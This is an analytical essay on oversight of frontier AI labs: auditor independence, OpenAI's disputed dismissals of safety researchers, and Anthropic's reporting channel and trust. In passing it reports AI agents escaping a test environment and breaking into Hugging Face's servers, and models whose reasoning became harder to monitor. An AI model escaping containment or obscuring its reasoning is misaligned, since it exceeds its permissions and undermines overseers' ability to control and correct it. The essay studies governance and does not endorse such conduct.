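AI labs mostly choose their own outside assessors, as Gujarat's factories did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposed that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Gujarat is good evidence that such changes can make auditors more truthful, at least when combined with back-checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for less in one respect, saying that lead auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company they audit and suggesting public registers of auditors' interests. But wanting a factory's business again was enough to make Gujarat's auditors shade their reports, even if they owned no shares in it.

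Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while AI has only a few frontier developers and few people qualified to assess them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may pick from a narrow group of auditors. Choosing at random among three assessors would still stop a lab from picking the most lenient, but each could expect to work with that lab again. Assessors also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year at a time for the same reason, though Tirole advised keeping such relationships short.

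Back-checks would work for part of an AI assessment. A second team could give the same version of a model the same test, with the same tools and settings, and see whether the score was similar. A search for the most dangerous thing a model can do is harder to repeat, because a more skilled or persistent team will find more. If the first team found less, it might have been less capable rather than dishonest.

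Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is harder still. Gujarat's auditors compared a physical measurement with a legal limit, and no such limit exists for a model's overall safety. Honest specialists can disagree, so paying an assessor for agreeing with a second team would reward her for guessing that team's opinion. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends defining an audit's goals as precisely as possible. This would make more of the audit repeatable, but precise goals can also leave out a danger nobody thought of.

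The study could detect lenient auditing partly because it had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, enough for chance errors to average out. An assessor who judges a handful of AI models a year could be lenient for a long time before anyone could tell the leniency from honest disagreement.

Who appoints an auditor matters more when her findings are hard to verify. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) similarly recommends that a public body, or an auditor it appoints, carry out the most critical assessments, and it counts high verification costs among the things that make an assessment critical. But having a public body appoint the auditor would not be enough to change what a lab does. In Gujarat, factories slightly over the pollution limit mostly carried on as before, even with honest auditors, because the board rarely punished such factories severely.

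## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: safety staff dismissed by the company they assess

A factory in Gujarat that disliked its auditor's readings could replace the auditor the following year, but an AI lab can dismiss its safety staff faster because most of them work at will. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of a serious security incident. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, and one of them believes the company punished them for putting safety first. The public evidence does not show who is right, but OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before.

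### Exit agreements that put earned shares at risk

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The news site Vox revealed that the agreement also forbade them to mention it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was most of what they owned.

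A company usually has less hold over people once they leave. Ed Pierson had already retired when he wrote to Boeing's directors, so nobody could dismiss him. But OpenAI's agreements kept the possible loss, L, high even after people left. A former employee with $1 million in vested equity who thought she had a one in five chance of losing it would speak only if p × B exceeded $200,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million. He later told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

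Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take vested equity back. He may have signed them without noticing the provision. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promise. The company may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out.

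According to Whistleblower Network News, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and in July 2024 five senators asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators.

### Two accounts of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cites The Information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

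Aschenbrenner gave his version that June. He had written a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign states from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he shared it with some of the directors. He said human resources gave him a warning for this. When the company dismissed him some months later, its main official reason was that about six months earlier he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about preparing for AGI and asked for comments. He said that he had removed the sensitive parts first and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. But he also said the company told him that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning", according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, a blog post reviewing his statements.

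An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation".

Aschenbrenner accepts that he sent the document out, but he and OpenAI disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether he would have kept his job if he had never written to the directors. A company can punish a real breach of its rules more harshly because the employee has annoyed somebody. Aschenbrenner says this happened to him, but the public has only his word for what the company told him.

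If his account is right, the warning is more troubling than the dismissal, because an AI lab's directors cannot learn what executives don't tell them if employees get into trouble for writing to them. At WorldCom, the auditors got their findings past the finance chief by taking them to a director.

### "Right to Warn" and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all the current ones signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

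The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", as quoted by The Verge Today. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while few laws covered the dangers that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four promises. The companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding earned equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks in public if they protected trade secrets. The companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

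The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide for herself when the other processes had failed. An employee who was wrong about the danger could still give a competitor valuable information. But without a promise like this, a company could keep a danger secret by ignoring every internal complaint about it.

OpenAI set up a safety hotline for employees that year. In August 2024 two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked Altman how staff were using it and how the company followed up on their reports, according to CapEdge. In October OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which lists where employees can take complaints inside the company, including anonymously. The policy also confirms that they may go to government agencies and forbids retaliation against them for doing so.

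This was a clear improvement on the exit agreements. But safety researchers also talk constantly to people at nonprofits, universities and other labs. A right to contact a government agency does not cover those conversations, and in 2026 what researchers could say in them became the centre of the dispute.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one.

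An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

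Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, so they mostly disagree about whether to call the result a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The Next Web gives arguments for both arrangements. When one team owned the whole assessment, regulators and staff knew whom to hold responsible. But other teams can ignore a central team's warnings, and specialists may understand a model better if they work next to the people building it. In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The company could evidently still stop a model, although it did not say who had made the decision.

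The reporting line matters more here than the name. In the Three Lines Model, the people who test a model for dangerous abilities should be able to challenge the people who build it. The Next Web describes the specialists as working inside the teams that ship the product, but if they all report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, they still have a separate boss. But the head of safety may not be very independent. OpenAI had folded its safety staff back into the research division in July, so she presumably answers to the executives in charge of building the models.

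### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

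All three had worked on ways to keep advanced AI under human supervision. Before joining OpenAI, they and researchers from several companies had started a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. At OpenAI, Korbak looked into why such monitoring had become harder with the company's newest models, known as Astra. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

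In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say in that statement what the information was or who had received it.

A week later the three researchers published the letter they had written to OpenAI's safety bodies. The company replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to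 the Hugging Face incident. It never publicly gave a separate reason for each person, so the reasons in this table are those the researchers have described.

| | Reason, as the researcher describes it | Reply | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being developed | Which messages broke which rule |
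| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove it, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive email by accident | What the email was, and whether IT's records support her |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations" | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details first, and understood that senior people supported the work | What he shared, with whom, and who had approved it |

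Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He received the reason for his dismissal verbally, not in writing. According to AP, Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

Later that month the Journal reported how OpenAI had investigated the three, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes that report. In September The Information had published an article about Astra, which supposedly used a design that improved its performance but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging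 app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), it found that they had set messages in their chats with him to disappear.

The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They deny being The Information's source, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours that someone had shared a board memo, but say OpenAI never asked them about it. Their letter did not mention Signal, the phones or Greenblatt. This may be because they had something awkward to explain, or because OpenAI never told them that the chats were the reason for their dismissal.

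Greenblatt's employer was familiar with OpenAI's safety work. When Congress asked about the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI referred it to independent assessments by METR and Redwood, according to Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI staff therefore had legitimate reasons to talk to people at both organisations that summer, though not necessarily to tell them everything.

### Who received the letter, and what they could do

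Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most power. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. It is now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the Foundation's directors choose its members. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in October 2025, the committee can demand extra safeguards and stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own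 safety thresholds.

Those powers concern models and safety practices and do not include a right to hire, protect or reinstate anyone. The committee could argue that frightened researchers are a safety problem and ask the executives to rehire the three. Forcing the executives to do so would require the Foundation's board to use its power over the directors of the business, which is a very large step to take over three jobs.

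OpenAI's management appoints the Safety Advisory Group from the company's staff. The group reviews reports on what a model can do and makes recommendations before release, as Warren and Trahan noted in their 2024 letter. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision. The group cannot order anything, including a reinstatement, and the company could dismiss its members as easily as it dismissed Korbak.

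The Mission Advisory Council's name suggests that it only gives advice, but who appoints it and whether it has any power over models or staff are unconfirmed.

None of the three offers employees a real way to appeal a dismissal. The committee can stop a model's release, but it has no published power to stop the company from dismissing the person who warned about the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but its real authority depends on how much it learns from staff whose jobs it cannot protect.

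### Responses since October

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to "express concern over your decision to fire apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

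The letter set a deadline of 13 November, but the 20 members belonged to the minority party in the House and could not force OpenAI to answer. By early December, no reply, independent review of the dismissals, or lawsuit by the three seemed to have become public. A private settlement or a confidential complaint to a government agency is possible.

The staff have not repeated their 2023 mass threat to resign either, which is not very surprising. This time they would have had to side with three colleagues against the chief executive, with no offer from Microsoft to fall back on and without being able to see the evidence.

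### Can we infer suppression from the dismissals?

It is fairly easy to argue that the dismissals were an act of suppression. OpenAI abruptly dismissed people who worked with outside investigators, shortly after those investigators had published an embarrassing report. All three people dismissed had wanted the company to limit designs that might make its models more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI has not published its evidence. Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to Altman about "OpenAI's reported steps to limit independent accountability", according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

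The House Democrats' letter adds a possible reason for staff to look outside the company for help. It cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives answered that slower testing would put the release schedule at risk. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of an earlier reply to them.

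But most of these facts would look much the same if OpenAI had simply been enforcing its rules. Researchers who talk to outsiders every day are the most likely both to irritate executives and to accidentally reveal a secret. An investigation into a leak about Astra's design would naturally begin with people who knew about the design and disliked it. Employers also tend to say little about why they dismissed someone, whatever the reason, because they want to avoid lawsuits and protect any secrets involved.

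The disappearing messages are ambiguous too. Somebody might use them to pass on secrets, or because she expects the company to search her phone. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email to keep Altman from seeing it. Many people who work on security leave the setting on for all their chats.

OpenAI also has a strong interest in confidentiality. A new model's design may cost billions of dollars to develop, and a rival could use it within months. Weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Safety can also require secrecy, because publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to get round them. If safety staff could ignore confidentiality rules whenever they thought it was justified, the company would soon stop telling them anything sensitive, and they would become worse at their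 jobs.

OpenAI also invited METR in and let it publish, which counts against suppression. The three call that collaboration one of their "proudest achievements". But a company could welcome a formal investigation and still resent the informal conversations around it.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and, in early 2026, a senior safety executive. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* says that she had opposed plans for AI erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Six disputed dismissals in under three years are worrying. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in other departments it dismissed for leaks or misconduct over the same period, so we can't say whether it treats safety staff more harshly.

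So the dismissals on their own are weak evidence of suppression, but they are rather better evidence of a bad procedure, because OpenAI made the rules, investigated the alleged breach, judged it, chose the penalty and kept the evidence. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and his colleagues say that it was still developing some of them during the investigation. OpenAI could answer this without revealing secrets about its models by publishing these policies and the dates they took effect.

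The effect on the remaining staff depends little on OpenAI's motive. The hypothetical auditor speaks only if she thinks her chance of losing her job is below about 22%, even when the board reads her report and only the board can dismiss her. If the dismissals raise her estimate from 10% to 25%, she keeps quiet, even if all three people deserved to be dismissed. Clear rules would help staff avoid whatever the three did wrong. Staff who don't know what that was may stop talking to outsiders altogether, even about things they are allowed to discuss.

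### What an independent review would need to see

OpenAI does not have to justify a dismissal of at-will staff unless they bring a legal claim, so a review would probably need the consent of the company or its directors. The reviewer would need at least the following:

- The written policies in force on the day of each alleged breach, with earlier versions, and any special instructions for the Hugging Face investigation.
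- The messages themselves, or what remains of them. METR and Greenblatt may have copies of what OpenAI cannot recover, and they could say what they learned from the three that they did not already know.
- The original documents beside the versions that Balesni shared, and his exchanges with his managers and the directors about them.
- IT's record of Wang's requests to remove her access, the log of which emails she opened, and the executive's account of what she reported.
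- The investigators' file, including who opened the case, when, whom else they looked at, and what the people who made the final decision knew about the researchers' safety work.
- Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things.

We could learn the most about motive from the last item. In an invented example, 20 employees had similar chats with outsiders, four of the 20 had campaigned against less readable models, and OpenAI dismissed three people, all of them campaigners. If it had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three would be campaigners would be about 1 in 285 (4 ÷ 1,140). Even that result would not prove retaliation, because the campaigners might have revealed more than the others did. But if OpenAI had dismissed engineers and salespeople for the same conduct, the suspicion of retaliation would mostly disappear.

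After the 2023 crisis, the new directors hired WilmerHale, and OpenAI published only a summary of what the firm found. The Safety and Security Committee could commission a better review by choosing a firm that does no other work for OpenAI, agreeing on the scope with the three researchers and promising in advance to publish the findings, with trade secrets removed. The researchers would also have to give the reviewer their phones and let METR and Greenblatt speak freely.

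Such a review might well reach a different conclusion about each of them. Reviewers could check most of Wang's account against IT's records in an afternoon. Korbak's case depends on what the rules said during a few hurried weeks in August. Balesni's depends on what senior people had led him to believe they supported.

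## Anthropic: a reporting channel run by executives and a trust that elects directors

None of the three bodies that received the dismissed researchers' letter at OpenAI had a published power to protect them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has stronger formal safeguards. It has published rules for employees who want to report a breach of its safety policy, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. But executives run the reporting channel and supply most of the trustees' information.

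### One report, from an engineer to the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the current version, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its safeguards. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is in charge of carrying out the policy. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

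Suppose an engineer reads in the latest Risk Report that software monitors what Anthropic's models do inside the company. She knows her team turned the monitoring off a month ago because it slowed their work.

She first has to decide whether this breaks the policy. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. So turning off the monitoring is not necessarily a breach, but turning it off without telling anyone probably is. She can't find any record of the change, so she decides to report it.

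She can report by email, or anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Anthropic's compliance team helps handle reports, but the RSO investigates them by default. She can choose another recipient instead, and at least one option must be an executive who does not report to the RSO.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any confirmed problem and document the findings, but the RSP sets no deadline. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the investigators rejected. If the investigators confirm a report and decide it involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

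How soon the directors hear therefore depends on the RSO, who investigates the report. They should know within days if he decides that the missing monitoring was a serious danger, but they may not hear for three months if he thinks it was a minor lapse. Three months is nearly as long as the average gap between major AI models that Gomez and colleagues cite, and by then the company may have released the model that her report concerned.

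Even so, she is better off than the accountants at WorldCom, who knew of no independent place to report concerns. Directors who hear about rejected reports can at least notice if an investigator rejects nearly all of them. Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can compare what the company has written with what they see at work.

It is harder to know whether staff trust the channel. AIWI noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to commit publicly to monitoring how well its channel works. AIWI wants the company to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and what happens to the people who make them.

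Staff have reason to be wary of any internal channel. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison, but if the groups were the same, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

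### How the February 2026 rewrite changed what staff can report

The channel covers only breaches of the RSP. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI reviewed the channel's policy in December 2025. What an employee can report therefore depends on what the RSP requires, and Anthropic rewrote the RSP two months after that review.

The old version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the RSP has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

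In December 2025, an employee who thought Anthropic was about to release a model whose safeguards left an unacceptable risk could have reported this as a likely breach. By March 2026, with the same evidence and the same reporting channel, she might have had no breach to report, provided that Anthropic kept to its own plans and explained why it thought the benefits justified the risk.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of criticisms of the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since nobody can specify today exactly which tests a model should pass in two years. But flexibility means that executives rely more on judgment and less on rules, and employees can only report breaches of rules.

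Developers sometimes argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. Under the current version, if this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Their approval would be easy to check, and an employee who learned that the chief executive had gone ahead without it could report a clear breach. But the chief executive and the RSO are likely, in practice, to be the ones who first decide how large a part the argument played.

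### Reports about the people in charge

The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when it is unclear and investigates alleged breaches of it. A serious breach may therefore involve a decision he made himself.

In December 2025, a report about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The current RSP requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a member of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists her as both president and chair of the board, so sending the report to her would satisfy both versions. She co-founded the company with Kaplan, and both belong to the body that casts the founders' votes. She might well investigate him fairly, but an employee would have to take that on trust. The rule would be stronger if it required a director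 who is not an executive.

The RSP has no special rule for a report about the chief executive, so by default it would go to the RSO. The RSO and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, jointly decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether a release can go ahead, so a complaint about either decision would be about both men. The alternative executive probably works for Amodei as well. An employee would be better protected if she accused the RSO too, because that would bring in a member of the board. But Amodei is also a director, and his sister is the other director most involved in running the company.

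A complaint of retaliation has the weakest route of all. It goes either to a manager, who may be the person who retaliated, or to the personnel team, which works for the executives. Complaints to human resources achieved nothing at WorldCom. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches, but has given no one outside management the job of deciding whether it has kept that promise. AIWI could not tell what legal basis Anthropic had for describing these internal reports as legally protected.

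The channel mostly raises p, the chance that someone acts on an employee's report, because the RSO can hold back a model. It does much less to lower q, the chance that she loses her job. Anthropic does limit what she could lose after leaving, by promising not to impose terms that would discourage former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI used exit agreements with such terms until 2024.

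Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required its audit committee to provide a confidential route for complaints about its accounts. An employee who suspects false revenue figures therefore has a legal route to directors, while one who suspects that the company has ignored its rules on catastrophic risk normally starts with an executive. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have internal auditors, but that rule does not apply to Anthropic.

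### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. He thought they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

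Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. It had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

In those posts Coxon objected to the whole enterprise, but competing to build more capable models does not break the RSP. The most relevant rule applies only when Anthropic is well ahead. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Coxon was complaining about a close race, where this promise does not apply. If he had sent his posts through the channel, the RSO could properly have found no breach.

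Widening the channel to cover more kinds of concerns would not necessarily help. An investigator can check the logs to see whether a team turned off its monitoring, but whether Anthropic should be building such models at all is a question about the company's purpose, and an RSO who helped found the company should not be the one to judge it.

The trustees would be a better audience, since their job is to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. But the RSP gives staff no way to reach them. Coxon could argue with his managers or speak to the public, and he chose the public. We can't tell how many of his colleagues agreed with him, because agreeing in public is much riskier for people who still work there.

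### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office that October, when the fifth seat was empty. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

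The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. The number they can elect has grown over time, and since February 2026 it has been four out of seven. One of the four seats needs a further approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority of the board.

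They lost that majority about a month later, when one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's charter. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trustees still had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had not used it.

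The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can be renewed indefinitely. This protects them well from management, which cannot replace an awkward trustee with a more agreeable one. A trustee who annoys the other trustees is less secure, since they decide whether she stays.

Executives can still offer a trustee a job. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Tirole counted jobs of this kind among the favours that can compromise a supervisor. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. But barring trustees from having a financial stake makes little sense if they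 can move straight into a senior post at the company. Requiring them to wait a year or two before joining it would solve most of this problem.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic went public with five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, which elects three directors | Yes |
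| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The founders can fill the three remaining seats without anyone else's support. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Their share of the vote lapses if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), but the founders hardly need those votes while they control a majority.

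On this evidence, the trustees have the stronger position on the board. If their four directors agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive over every founder's objection. The dismissal might not last, because shareholders have always had a way to change the Trust itself.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details, which left outsiders unable to tell how easily shareholders could overrule the trustees. In October 2026, loops found no way in the company's charter to cancel the Trust's share without its consent,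 and concluded that the mechanism must be in the still-unpublished trust agreement.

The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as their special share lasts.

This gives Anthropic's staff a formal role. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, so they had to threaten to resign before the board would take Altman back. If Anthropic's trustees had their directors dismiss Dario Amodei, his employees could support the other founders in a vote without having to risk their jobs or shares. A dismissal that the staff did not understand would probably fail faster than Altman's did.

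If the founders need the employees' votes, however, employees who trusted the trustees could protect them by withholding those votes. They would need to know why the trustees had acted. Murati and the OpenAI directors never told their colleagues why they had acted, and Anthropic's trustees would need to be much more open with employees.

### Should executives run the channel?

There are good reasons to give reports to an executive first. An RSO who understands how the company trains its models can tell within minutes whether a missing monitor is a minor problem or an emergency, while a director from a drug company might need a week of briefings. He can also act the same day, because he approves releases and oversees the resources for safety work. Boeing's engineers raised their doubts about MCAS with colleagues who had no such powers, and the chief project engineer never heard about those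 doubts.

The directors above him also have more freedom than most to put safety first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can defend this as part of the job. People who make no money from the model's release elected four of the seven directors.

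These advantages depend on what the directors and trustees find out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice, and they need to know what is going on to do either well. Management briefs them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. They also receive each Risk Report, with staff comments, but normally only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report.

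Including the staff's comments is a sensible precaution because it shows the trustees some of the disagreement. But an executive who wanted to hide a problem could leave it out of the briefings, and the reports would still look complete to the trustees. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the trustees have little chance of informing themselves, so they have less real authority than formal authority. OpenAI's old board was in much the same position.

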